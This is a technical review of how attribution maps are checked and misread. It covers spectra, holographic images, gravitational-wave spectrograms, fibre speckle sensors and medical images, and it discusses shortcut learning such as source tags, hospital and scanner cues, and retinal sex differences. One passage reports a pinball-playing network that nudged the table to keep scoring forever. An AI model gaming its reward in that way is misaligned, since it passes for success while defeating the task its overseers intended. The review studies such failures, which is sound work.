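They also divide by the total over all wavenumbers. They keep the sign of the response because a filter may turn a peak upside down, so that a taller peak gives a more negative response. But because Grad-AM discards the size of the response, it shows where a stronger response would raise the score, including places where the filter barely responded. If a filter responds with 0.01 at one wavenumber and 5 at another, and the derivative is 2 at both, Grad-AM gives both the value 2, whereas HiResCAM gives 0.02 and 10.

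Chin and colleagues checked the new maps against peaks that grow as the amount of toxin increases. Grad-AM marked the peaks at 975, 1,360 and 1,390 cm⁻¹ but did not strongly mark those at 1,061 and 1,132 cm⁻¹. It also marked 903, 1,152 and 1,177 cm⁻¹, where the average spectrum has no peak. The researchers suggest that the network detected features there that are not visible by eye. They attribute the missing peaks to variation between the treated samples, and have some evidence for this: the map tended to be positive where treated samples varied less than untreated ones. But if every match, miss and extra mark can be explained, comparing the map with these peaks cannot show that it is wrong.

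The small number of measurements is a more serious problem. There were 43 spectra of each kind, 22 for training and validation and 21 for testing. Mixing pairs of spectra in nine proportions increased these to 2,079 and 1,890. The reported accuracy of 99.2% is therefore based on very few independent measurements. An accidental difference between membrane patches could separate the two groups, and an accurate map would then highlight that difference. Fresh membranes, prepared and measured separately, would test both the network and the interpretation of its map.

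### Reading single peaks

Maps often look more precise than the data behind them. Wen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid diagnosis of bacterial vaginosis using machine-learning-assisted surface-enhanced Raman spectroscopy*, used silver particles to amplify the Raman signal of vaginal fluid and trained a convolutional network to recognise the infection. They concluded from Grad-CAM that the network focuses on five peaks. They interpreted the peak at 1,552 cm⁻¹ as a sign of infection and the one at 1,560 cm⁻¹ as a sign of its absence.

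These two peaks are 8 cm⁻¹ apart, and the instrument's resolution was 4.7–8.6 cm⁻¹, so it could barely separate them, if at all. The tables don't clearly distinguish them either, since Wen and colleagues assign both peaks to tryptophan, and the first also to porphyrin. A slight shift of one shared peak would explain the observation equally well. To distinguish the two explanations, they could move the peak by a few wavenumbers in a test spectrum, without changing its height, and record the output.

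Accuracy was 99.97% on the test set but about 90% on samples from 40 women outside the original group of 100, which is another reason for caution. The researchers had 50 spectra from each of the 100 women and used a standard function to split the spectra 6:2:2 into training, validation and test sets. Unless they kept each woman's spectra together, almost every test spectrum came from a woman who also had spectra in the training set, and the network could have succeeded partly by recognising individual women. A map computed for the original group may therefore include peaks that identify a person rather than an infection.

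Near-infrared spectra have broader bands, and the maps can be even broader. In *Convolutional Neural Network-Based Models for Near-Infrared Prediction of Nutritional Quality*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted the protein and fibre content of animal feed from 3,222 samples of hay, silage, grain and mixed rations. Since the output is a quantity, they computed Grad-CAM from the derivative of the predicted percentage instead of a class score. They kept the rest of the method, including the ReLU, so a starch band that correctly lowers the protein estimate would disappear from the map.

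Yang and colleagues show the maps of two randomly chosen samples. The protein map was strongest at 1,500–1,600 and 2,000–2,100 nm, and the fibre map at 2,000–2,100 nm, with a weaker response up to 2,400 nm. They match these ranges to known absorption bands but warn that the match does not prove a chemical cause. They also suggest that protein was easier to predict because its signal is more localised.

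The map is too coarse to support that last point. The network halves the length of the spectrum six times before the layer Grad-CAM uses, which leaves 6 to 10 positions, depending on how the software treats the ends. Together they cover 1,386 nm, so each spans roughly 140–230 nm. The protein highlight at 1,500–1,600 nm is narrower than a single position, and its apparent width comes from interpolation. Each position also draws on a window of 318 input values, or about 640 nm, nearly half of the spectrum. The network also receives the slope of the absorption curve, which is zero at the top of a band, but the published figures lay the map over the original curve.

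Both maps are strong at 2,000–2,100 nm. The researchers attribute this to nitrogen–hydrogen and carbon–hydrogen bonds for protein, and to carbon–hydrogen and oxygen–hydrogen bonds in plant cell walls for fibre. Each explanation is chemically reasonable, but because the same range fits both constituents, it can't show that the network distinguishes between them.

Correlated wavelengths limit what a map can show about peaks, even when the map is sharp. Suppose a molecule has two peaks, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that always have the same height. Networks that compute *x*₁, *x*₂ or (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 will agree on every sample, but accurate maps will mark the first peak, the second or both. A blank peak may therefore be as informative as a marked one. Different substances can also be correlated. In hay and mixed rations, Yang and colleagues observed that the bands of water and carbohydrates changed along with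 protein content, so a network could estimate protein partly from those bands. Adding known amounts of protein to the same batch of feed would break the link and show whether the prediction still follows the protein.

### Outlines in holographic images

In optical diffraction tomography, a microscope illuminates a cell from many angles and records how its light interferes with a reference beam. Software converts each recording into a phase image, which shows how much the cell delayed the light, and combines these images into a three-dimensional map of refractive index. Dust, bubbles and unstable lasers spoil some phase images. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning-enabled image quality control in tomographic reconstruction*, trained a convolutional network to remove the spoiled images, using an expert's labels for images of bacteria. Its classifications matched the expert's on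 92% of test images, compared with an average of 76% for five physicists.

Ryu and colleagues show three kinds of map and prefer the one labelled "Grad-CAM", which outlines the bacteria in clean images and the fringes in noisy ones. The label is misleading because they made these maps by multiplying a class activation map by a guided backpropagation map, so the results resemble Guided Grad-CAM. The class activation map comes from the last convolutional layer, which receives a grid of only 4 × 4 cells, each about 32 pixels wide in the original image. All finer detail, including the outlines, comes from guided backpropagation. The class activation map also does not divide the score exactly among locations, because three fully connected layers follow the last convolutional layer.

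When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, the Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed. An untrained network might therefore outline the same bacteria and fringes. Ryu and colleagues cite that work as a source of further interpretation methods but do not report running its randomisation test. Without that test, the outlines are not evidence either way about whether the network learned to inspect the cell or the fringes.

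The expert called an image clean if the specimen was clearly visible and the background had no significant defects. A map that marks only the bacterium also leaves out the second condition, which depends on the whole background. Removing or adding fringes would be a more direct check. Regular fringes appear as sharp peaks in the image's spatial frequency spectrum, where software can remove them while leaving most of the cell intact. If the network relies on fringes, removing them should change its classification from noisy to clean, and adding artificial fringes to a clean image should change it to noisy.

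### Gravitational waves with a known track

Gravitational-wave detectors are interferometers several kilometres long. Their output is easier to interpret as a spectrogram, which shows the power at each time and frequency. Sasaoka, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae*, added nine simulated signals from collapsing stars to real noise from three detectors. They trained a network with two convolutional layers to identify the signal or classify the input as noise alone. Using only two layers helps keep the maps detailed.

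The simulations show which parts of a signal should matter. In most of them, the surface of the newborn neutron star oscillates at a frequency that rises with time, called the g-mode. In one signal, from a star of 25 solar masses, the main oscillation peaks around 1,100 Hz and a slower movement of the shock wave adds power around 100 Hz. Sasaoka and colleagues computed Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM maps and concluded that the network relies mainly on the g-mode and the low-frequency modes. This is encouraging because both come from the star rather than the detector. But they are also among the strongest parts of the signals, so a map of signal power alone would highlight them too.

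The researchers compared the three variants by Average Drop and a related score, Average Increase. Average Drop favours maps that mark the whole image. The simulations permit a stricter comparison because the researchers know each signal without its noise. They could compute the signal's track in the spectrogram, measure how much of each map falls on it, and do the same for a map of raw power. A method would have to score higher than the power map to show that it adds anything. Score-CAM may be at a disadvantage here because its baseline is a black image, which represents a detector with no noise.

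A map could follow the track perfectly even if the network relied on a shortcut. The simulations stop at different times because of the amount of computing they require, and the researchers filled the rest of each one-second recording with zeros before adding noise. Two signals have peak frequencies around 900 Hz, but one simulation ends 0.70 seconds after the core's collapse halts and the other after 0.89 seconds. The researchers shifted each signal at random by up to 0.15 seconds, so the first ends between 0.70 and 0.85 seconds into the recording and the second no earlier than 0.89. If the signal is strong enough, the network could tell the two apart by their end times alone. A highlight on the late part of the g-mode could therefore reflect either the star's physics or the time at which the simulation ended. Cutting every signal to the length of the shortest, 0.56 seconds, and retraining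 would remove this cue.

### Speckle from a multimode fibre

A multimode fibre carries light in many patterns at once, called modes, each of which travels at its own speed. At the exit the modes overlap and interfere. If mode *m* has strength *cₘ*, shape *ψₘ*(*r*) across the fibre and phase *φₘ*, the camera records at point *r*

I(r) = Σₘ cₘ²ψₘ(r)² + 2 Σ cₘcₙψₘ(r)ψₙ(r) cos(φₘ − φₙ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of modes. Heating changes the fibre's refractive index and length, and therefore the phases. Pressing or bending it can also move light from one mode to another, which changes the strengths. Either way, the intensity changes wherever the affected modes overlap, which is usually across most of the image.

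An example with two modes shows how this affects a map. Suppose the first mode has the value 1 across the whole image, and the second has the value 1 in the left half and −1 in the right. With a phase difference θ, the intensities are 2 + 2cos θ on the left and 2 − 2cos θ on the right. These always add up to 4, so either half contains all the image's information about θ. One network could use the left half, another the right half and a third both, and all three could make identical predictions. Their maps would differ, but each would be accurate. A highlighted area on such a map shows which speckles the network used, but other speckles may contain the same temperature information.

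The hot spot also moves as the phase θ changes. At θ = 90°, both halves have an intensity of 2, and one more degree of phase changes each by 0.035. At θ = 0°, the left half is at its brightest, 4, but one degree changes it by only 0.0003. The brightest grain can therefore be the least sensitive, and a grain that matters at 20 °C may be useless at 21 °C. Methods that multiply by the input or by a filter's response may favour bright grains even when they are insensitive. The hot spot doesn't correspond to a place along the fibre. In a uniform fibre whose modes don't exchange light, the phase change adds up along the length, so heating one metre by 2 °C has the same effect as heating two metres by 1 °C.

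*Application of Graph Based Vision Transformers Architectures for Accurate Temperature Prediction* (Sebastian, 2025) uses attention and saliency maps on simulated speckle patterns. The data were 601 patterns at temperatures from 0 to 120 °C, in steps of 0.2 °C. The best model, a transformer, had a mean absolute error of 1.15 °C, lower than the errors of the convolutional networks in the comparison. The models received an edge-filtered version of each pattern, so the saliency maps refer to changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels rather than to the original brightness values.

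The low error does not show that the transformer learned how modes respond to heat. About 70% of the patterns went into training. If Sebastian chose them at random, most test patterns were only 0.2 °C away from a training pattern. A program that finds the most similar training pattern and returns its temperature could have an error well below 1.15 °C, provided that similarity falls steadily with the difference in temperature. Leaving a whole range, such as 50–60 °C, out of training would be a harder test, and the model's maps would be more interesting if it passed.

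Researchers have also applied convolutional networks to speckle patterns. Sebastian cites earlier studies that used them to locate water leaks and to measure how far a fibre was twisted, and the pipe-heating sensor of Lou and colleagues is another example. For all such sensors, experiments on the pattern would reveal more than a coloured patch on a heat map. The simplest is to crop the image and train a separate network on each quarter. If the networks all do about equally well, the information is spread out and the position of a hot spot means little. To learn what an existing network uses, an engineer could replace one quarter of a pattern with the same quarter of a pattern recorded at another temperature. Unlike covering the quarter with a grey patch, this keeps real speckle everywhere except at the seams. If the prediction moves towards the other temperature, the network relies on that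 quarter.

In a simulation, an engineer can shift the phase of a single mode instead of altering one region, then recompute the whole pattern and record the new prediction. Repeating this for every mode shows which modes the network is sensitive to, and the engineer can compare these with how strongly heat should affect each mode. Light in the fibre could also produce every one of these altered patterns, which is not true of a pattern with a region removed.

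Testing a network on another fibre shows what kind of rule it has learned. A second fibre of the same type mixes its modes differently and produces an unrelated pattern at the same temperature. A network that has memorised the grains of the first fibre's pattern will fail on the second, and even a perfectly faithful map of that network describes only the first fibre. One that uses how quickly the pattern changes has a better chance of working on both. The heating sensor of Lou and colleagues already takes such measures of change as input, and removing them one at a time would show which ones its alarm depends on.

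## Shortcuts and new features found in image recognition models

Photographs and medical images rarely come with equations or line tables that can be used to check a map. An auditor can still alter an image and see whether the prediction changes, and the most convincing audits pair a map with this kind of test. The shortcuts in the following cases arose unintentionally from how people collected or prepared the images.

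### A source tag on horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two programs that recognised objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older kind of program that summarises the statistics of many small patches of a picture and applies a simple rule to the summary. Both recognised horses well by the usual accuracy test.

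Maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) marked the horse and its rider for the convolutional network, but mostly the lower left corner of the photograph for the Fisher-vector classifier. That corner contained a tag naming the photograph's source, and about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers cut out the tag, the Fisher-vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

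These two tests are strong evidence because they change the tag and almost nothing else. Lapuschkin and colleagues also expect the classifier to fail on horses in the real world. That is probably too pessimistic, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag and the classifier still did well on the class as a whole.

The map helped mainly by showing the researchers which corner of the picture to look at. Someone could have found the tag without it, because if a fifth of the horse pictures have one, the chance of seeing none in 30 chosen at random is about one in a thousand. But people seldom look through a collection this large, and no one had noticed the tags.

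Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that played a computer version of pinball. Its maps did not highlight the flippers, and recordings of the games showed that the network instead nudged the virtual table to keep the ball rolling back and forth over a scoring switch forever. The maps added little here, because anyone who watched the ball would have noticed this.

### Sorting maps into groups

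Looking at maps one by one is slow and may miss rare shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a whole class into groups. It computes an LRP map for every image, shrinks the maps to the same small size and links similar ones. Then it looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.

To find the number of groups, the program writes the links as a matrix and computes its eigenvalues. In a simple version, each map's number of links goes on the diagonal and −1 marks each link. If six maps form two separate groups of three, with every map linked to the others in its group, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. If one stray link joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The large jump after the second value still indicates two groups. A person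 then looks at a few maps from each group to work out what they have in common.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher-vector classifier's relevance maps for horse pictures: a horse with a rider, a tag in upright pictures, hurdles and other riding equipment, and a tag in wide pictures. SpRAy compares maps by where they are bright, so the tag produced two groups because its position differs between upright and wide pictures. A cue whose position changes in every picture, such as a randomly placed watermark, might not form a group at all.

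SpRAy also found a fault in the convolutional network. The network accepted only square images, so software had filled the edges of other photographs. In aeroplane photographs the filling was mostly plain blue, and one group of maps highlighted this filling. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected maps of all 20 classes by hand. When they filled the edges differently, the network's output changed strongly. Repeating the accuracy test with several kinds of filling would have exposed the fault without a map, but somebody would have needed to suspect the filling first.

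Different groups of maps do not always correspond to different rules in the network. Sixt and colleagues found that many LRP maps depend only weakly on the class, so the groups might reflect the layout of the photographs. To check for this, Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped the raw images. If the same groups appear there, the maps have added no information to the grouping.

Later work made the results easier to inspect. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) takes an intermediate result of the sorting, which gives similar maps similar coordinates, and plots it as points on a plane. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeated the analysis on handwritten zeros, half of them red and the rest white. The maps fell into two clear groups,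 which the researchers interpreted as recognition by colour and recognition by shape. This was an easy case, since half of the images contained the cue and the researchers knew what to expect.

### Hospitals and scanners in chest X-rays

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) describes the pneumonia network that learned to identify hospitals. Its most telling result came from a simple model that ignored the images and used only each hospital system's pneumonia rate. That model reached an AUC of 0.861 on pooled X-rays from two systems. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

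A made-up example shows how this can happen. Hospital A supplies X-rays of 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have pneumonia, and hospital B supplies X-rays of 3,000 patients, 30 of whom have it. A rule that gives every patient at A a high score and every patient at B a low one gives a high score to 91% of the patients with pneumonia and a low score to 81% of the others. Counting ties as half, its AUC is 0.86. Within each hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5.

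The simple model's result shows that a high AUC on the pooled X-rays is no evidence that the network used the lungs, although it does not prove that the network used the hospital. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would remove any advantage from knowing the hospital. The paper warns that a single hospital may have the same problem if it uses one scanner for intensive care and another for outpatients, so the AUC may need to be calculated separately for each scanner too.

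DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to audit networks that detected COVID-19 from X-rays, and concluded that the networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The networks seemed accurate but failed in new hospitals, which independently supports this conclusion. They blame how researchers obtained the training images. If the positive X-rays come from one group of hospitals and the negative ones from another, any difference between the two groups predicts the label.

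A fall in accuracy at a new hospital can show that something is wrong without any explanation method, but it doesn't show which cue is responsible, and some of the fall may come from differences between patients. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good results on outside data do not guarantee that a network relies on signs of the disease. A second collection may contain the same shortcut, for example if its healthy patients also came from a different source than its sick patients.

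Explanation maps can look reassuring even when the data are biased. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to outline the lungs and another to classify them. The LRP maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but the experiments still indicated a bias in the X-ray collection. If one group of X-rays is sharper than the other, for example, the difference also exists inside the lungs, so a map may mark the lungs even when the network relies on sharpness.

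*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for shortcuts in X-ray collections without using attribution maps. Its "detectives" are networks that each respond to one possible shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective separates a collection's positive X-rays from its negative ones with an AUC reliably different from 0.5, the collection contains that shortcut. The method found differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals.

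If a detective were responding to changes in lung contrast caused by COVID-19 itself, it should have responded in the other three collections too. The method can find only the shortcuts for which somebody has built a detective, and it shows that a shortcut is available, not that a particular diagnostic network uses it.

A shortcut can also spread from one network to many others. Engineers often take a large network that someone else has trained, use it to turn each image into a list of numbers, and train a small classifier on the list. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a set of tools for examining these lists, warns that a shortcut encoded in them can carry over to several tasks. It cites earlier cases in which networks took a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung and the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly. Doctors use drains to treat collapsed lungs, so such a network finds patients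 who have already been diagnosed. Training a small classifier to identify the scanner from the list is a quick check that needs no map, but it again shows only that the list contains this information.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an altered copy of an input that answers the question "What would have to change for the network to give a different answer?" DeGrave and colleagues used generative adversarial networks alongside their other explanation methods. In such a system one network produces images while a second tries to distinguish them from real ones, until the first produces convincing images. In one common design, the program looks for the image *x′* that minimises

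(shortfall of the desired class score) + λ‖x′ − x‖

where *x* is the original and *x′* must be an image that the generator can produce. The second term keeps the copy close to the original. Without the generator, the search might end with an imperceptible change like the one that turned a panda into a "busby".

Counterfactual images can show the effects of features that a map can't distinguish. If dermatologists draw on the skin around suspicious moles before photographing them, a map that highlights the edge of a mole doesn't show whether the network relies on the ink, the mole's colour or its outline. An otherwise identical copy without the ink shows whether the ink matters. Counterfactual images can also show changes in sharpness or contrast, which affect the whole picture.

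The generator can also mislead an auditor. If nearly every collapsed lung in its training images has a drain, the generator may add the drain and the collapse together, and the auditor cannot tell which one changed the prediction. Some generators convert images from one group to another, such as from negative to positive, without using the classifier. Their output shows how the groups differ, including differences the classifier may not use. An auditor therefore has to run the classifier on the altered images and, where possible, change one feature at a time.

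*RoentMod* presents a model that edits chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts. The paper sorts existing audits into heatmaps, direct tests for a shortcut, and counterfactual editing. These methods complement each other because a heatmap can suggest where to look, editing can show what to change, and a direct test can measure how much the shortcut matters across a whole collection.

### Refried beans in knee X-rays

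Some shortcuts are obvious only because the task is absurd. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large study of knee disease, to train convolutional networks to "predict" whether a person avoided refried beans or beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a later paper about the language of artificial intelligence, describes the bean predictions as moderately accurate and their saliency maps as spurious.

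That paper overstates its case when it adds that the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. An X-ray can contain indirect information about diet. If clinics in different regions serve people with different eating habits, anything that identifies the clinic helps to predict diet. According to InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the researchers identified X-ray equipment and clinic markers as cues of this kind. They had little success in removing such cues, because the networks learned other hidden patterns instead. Healthcare in Europe reports that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

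The maps alone could not have exposed the mistake. If the label had been "early arthritis" instead of "avoids beans", a reader would probably have accepted a highlighted joint. The result was suspicious because beans leave no mark on the knee. For an ordinary diagnosis, a comparable check is to train a second network to predict something the image should not reveal, such as the clinic or the year. If the second network succeeds, the engineer can test the original one on patients from the same clinic and year to see how much of its accuracy remains.

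*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* reviews 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 on finding and correcting shortcuts. Such papers mostly describe shortcuts that somebody noticed, and those with absurd predictions are memorable. If an engineer looks at fifty maps, sees nothing odd and releases a network that relies on the scanner, nobody publishes the case. We therefore can't use published successes to estimate how often maps reveal a shortcut. Experiments with planted cues are better suited to this, and in them the maps usually failed to reveal the shortcut when the auditor did not know what to look for.

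### Sex differences in retinal photographs

An unexpected cue can also be a real feature of the body. Ophthalmologists do not learn to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, but Poplin and colleagues trained networks to do it on nearly 1.8 million images and reached an AUC of 0.97. Their maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of the images they examined and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps did not show how the disc or vessels differ between men and women.

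In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) looked for specific differences. They drew ideas from the explanations and tested them on images that the network had never received. First they trained a convolutional network on 3,306 images, excluding diseased eyes so that a disease more common in one sex could not become a shortcut. The AUC was 0.66 on test images from a public collection and 0.73 on images from a hospital in Vancouver, well above chance but far below the earlier result.

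Delavari and colleagues then made Guided Grad-CAM maps, which mainly marked the optic disc and the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. This is weak evidence about what the network had learned, because Guided Grad-CAM can trace an image's visible structures even when the weights are random. They had also trained a network on shuffled labels to check that its accuracy was no better than chance. Comparing the two networks' maps would have shown how much of the pattern depended on sex.

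The researchers also started from real retinal photographs and changed the pixels to raise the score for "male" or "female". This is feature visualisation, but the result resembles a counterfactual image because it starts from a real photograph. The "male" versions gained thick tubes like blood vessels and a sharper optic disc, and in the "female" versions the disc faded. An earlier version of the paper, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, also mentions a dark ring around the disc in the "male" versions. Unlike the maps, these pictures suggested both which property differed and in which direction. However, the researchers chose the settings that gave the most interpretable results.

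Delavari and colleagues derived 14 hypotheses from these observations, for example that men's retinas have more vessel branches, or that they have a larger optic disc. They measured the features in 100 new images, kept nine hypotheses and tested these again on 400 more. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations. The *p*-values are from the second test and are corrected for testing nine hypotheses.

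| Feature | Difference in 100 images | Difference in 400 images | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching points of the vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Darkness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
| Total length of the vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| Area covered by vessels, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.177 |
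| Area covered by vessels, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.404 |
| Area covered by vessels, whole image | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.416 |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.416 |

The first five differences passed the second test, with higher values in men. All nine differences were smaller in the second set of images, most by more than two thirds. This is normal when researchers keep only the largest differences from a small sample. Without the second set, the paper would have reported an enlarged optic disc in men as one of its strongest findings.

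Two of the five results are less secure than they appear in the table. The *p*-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in one direction. With two-sided tests, the corrected values for vessel length and the upper outer quarter would be about 0.09 and 0.10, while the other three would stay below 0.05. The 400 images also came from only 297 people, and two eyes of the same person are not independent measurements. The result for darkness around the disc weakened slightly (*p* = 0.053) when the researchers excluded eyes with mild, harmless abnormalities there, partly because fewer images remained.

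Some real differences may also have failed the test. The people in the 400 images were 43 years old on average, compared with 57 and 82 in the two collections used to develop the network, so a difference that appears only in old age would not have shown up. Vessel coverage of the macula, the area around the fovea, passed the first test (*p* = 0.028) but is missing from the second. Korot, Pontikos and Liu found evidence that this area matters without using a map. Their network identified sex correctly in 85.4% of healthy eyes but in only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea. This evidence is not conclusive, because the disease could have affected other parts of the image too.

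Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists in a session of about 15 minutes. The ophthalmologists' accuracy at picking the man's eye from a pair rose from 51.6% to 65.9%. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved just as much. Accuracy on pairs is equivalent to the AUC, so after training, people did about as well as the network.

It is less certain that the five features caused the improvement. If the measurements follow bell curves, always choosing the eye with more branching points would be right about 58% of the time. Combining all five features perfectly would give about 65% if they were independent, but four of them describe the same vessels. The participants may also have learned other cues from the session's 50 practice pairs, which came with the correct answers, or the test pairs may have differed more than the 400 images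 did. Testing a group that practised with answers but heard nothing about the features would separate the effect of practice from that of learning the features.

Researchers had already found similar differences without maps. Yamashita and colleagues compared about 40 measurements between men and women and found differences in the vessels, the optic disc and the area around it. Combining the measurements distinguished men from women with 77.9% accuracy. Delavari and colleagues point out that Yamashita and colleagues did not correct for testing so many measurements and chose them based on clinical knowledge. The explanations therefore gave a shorter list of hypotheses, some of them more precise, but pointed to the same general areas as the earlier work.

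Delavari and colleagues later returned to the subject with photographs of diabetic eye disease from 1,491 women and 1,476 men. According to the Centre for Brain Health, they matched the two groups for age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood sugar, so the network could not use differences in these as shortcuts. The first study had no data on ethnicity.

Statistical tests on fresh photographs can show that men's and women's eyes differ, but not that the network used the difference. The earlier version of the paper claims that the network uses the five features, because the hypotheses came from the network alone. But the pictures suggested 14 features, and a feature can differ between the sexes without affecting the score. Editing the photographs would test the claim directly. The researchers could darken the ring around the disc in a woman's photograph, or erase some fine branches in a man's,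 and run the network again. If darkening the ring raised the "male" score but darkening a similar area elsewhere did not, the network would be using the darkness of that ring.

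## Comparisons with expert markings and trials with users

Medical researchers often check a map by comparing it with a specialist's markings, which measures plausibility and doesn't require altering any images. Other researchers show explanations to people and test whether those people trust the network more, make better decisions or notice its mistakes. Neither approach tests faithfulness directly, although some of these studies had control conditions that are relevant to it.

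### Scoring the overlap

Intersection over union (IoU), which network dissection applies to filters, can also compare a map with an expert's outline. The researcher must first choose a threshold above which a pixel counts as marked. If a radiologist outlines 300 pixels, the map marks 500, and 200 are in both, the IoU is 200/600, or 0.33.

Pointing accuracy uses only the highest value in the map. As *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025) defines it, an image is a hit if that point lies inside the expert's marking and a miss if it does not:

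pointing accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

With 14 hits in 20 images, the accuracy is 0.70.

The threshold can affect the IoU as much as the map does. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) counts the top 30% of pixels as marked, while the example pictures in the transformer paper mark the top 5%. If a lesion fills 3% of the image and the map ranks the lesion's pixels highest, the IoU is 3/30 = 0.10 at the 30% threshold and 3/5 = 0.60 at 5%.

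Both scores can also make a map look better than it is. If the expert's box covers 40% of an image, a random point is a hit 40% of the time, so the transformer paper also reports IoU for a collection with large boxes. But IoU gives large lesions more weight than small ones. If one lesion in an image covers 900 pixels and four others cover 25 each, a map that marks only the large one has an IoU of 900/1,000 = 0.90, although it misses the other four.

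### Radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays

An IoU of 0.33 may be poor for a heart but respectable for a faint shadow, so it helps to know how well a second expert would do. For CheXlocalize, a collection of outlined chest X-rays, researchers had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding and three others outline them again. The researchers then compared the second group's outlines, and the maps from seven attribution methods, with the first group's outlines.

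Grad-CAM generally came closest of the seven methods. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was still 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists (95% confidence interval 18–30%), and its pointing accuracy was 29% lower (23–36%). The gap in IoU was widest for lung lesions, at 76%. These figures cover only images in which the network detected the finding, so diagnoses that the network missed do not lower the scores.

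Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), by 128% in the case of consolidation. These results contradict the researchers' conclusion that the maps are consistently worse than radiologists. The higher scores are probably because the two groups of radiologists drew the borders of these hazy areas differently, since it is hard to believe that Grad-CAM locates consolidation better than specialists do.

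The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.97, but Grad-CAM's IoU for them was only 0.16 and its pointing accuracy 0.36. The coarseness of the map could explain much of this. If each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels and a tube 4 pixels wide runs straight through it, the tube fills 128 of the cell's 1,024 pixels, so a map that marked exactly the right cells would have an IoU of 0.125. This fits the wider pattern in the data, where IoU rose with the size of the finding and fell when its shape was long or irregular.

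IoU also rose somewhat with the network's confidence, and the researchers suggest that maps may be safer to use when confidence is high. But this analysis included false alarms and missed findings, which can have no overlap, so part of the correlation may arise only because the network is more often right when its confidence is high.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, scored maps across all thresholds instead of choosing one. At each threshold, they computed precision, the share of the map's highlighted pixels that lie inside the expert's marking, and recall, the share of the expert's marking that the map covers. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises all thresholds in one number, which is 1 for a perfect map.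 They tested eight methods on X-rays with outlined pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and on X-rays with boxes around pneumonia.

| What marked the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all training and validation markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

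The average marking is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about the individual X-ray. For pneumonia it still outperformed every method except XRAI, which computes Integrated Gradients, adds them up within segments of the image and ranks the segments. Because lungs are in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, a map can score fairly well by marking the usual location. Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained on outlines for anyone who mainly wants to locate disease. This is good advice if outlines are available, but many researchers use attribution maps because they cannot afford to have thousands of images outlined.

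In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), one radiologist's gaze on chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.63 with the other radiologists' gaze, and the best version of Grad-CAM reached 0.44. But the radiologists' gaze correlated only 0.03 more strongly with their colleagues' gaze than with a general tendency to look at the centre. Most of the agreement between experts therefore reflected where people look on any chest X-ray, and a map could match their gaze without responding to anything specific to the patient.

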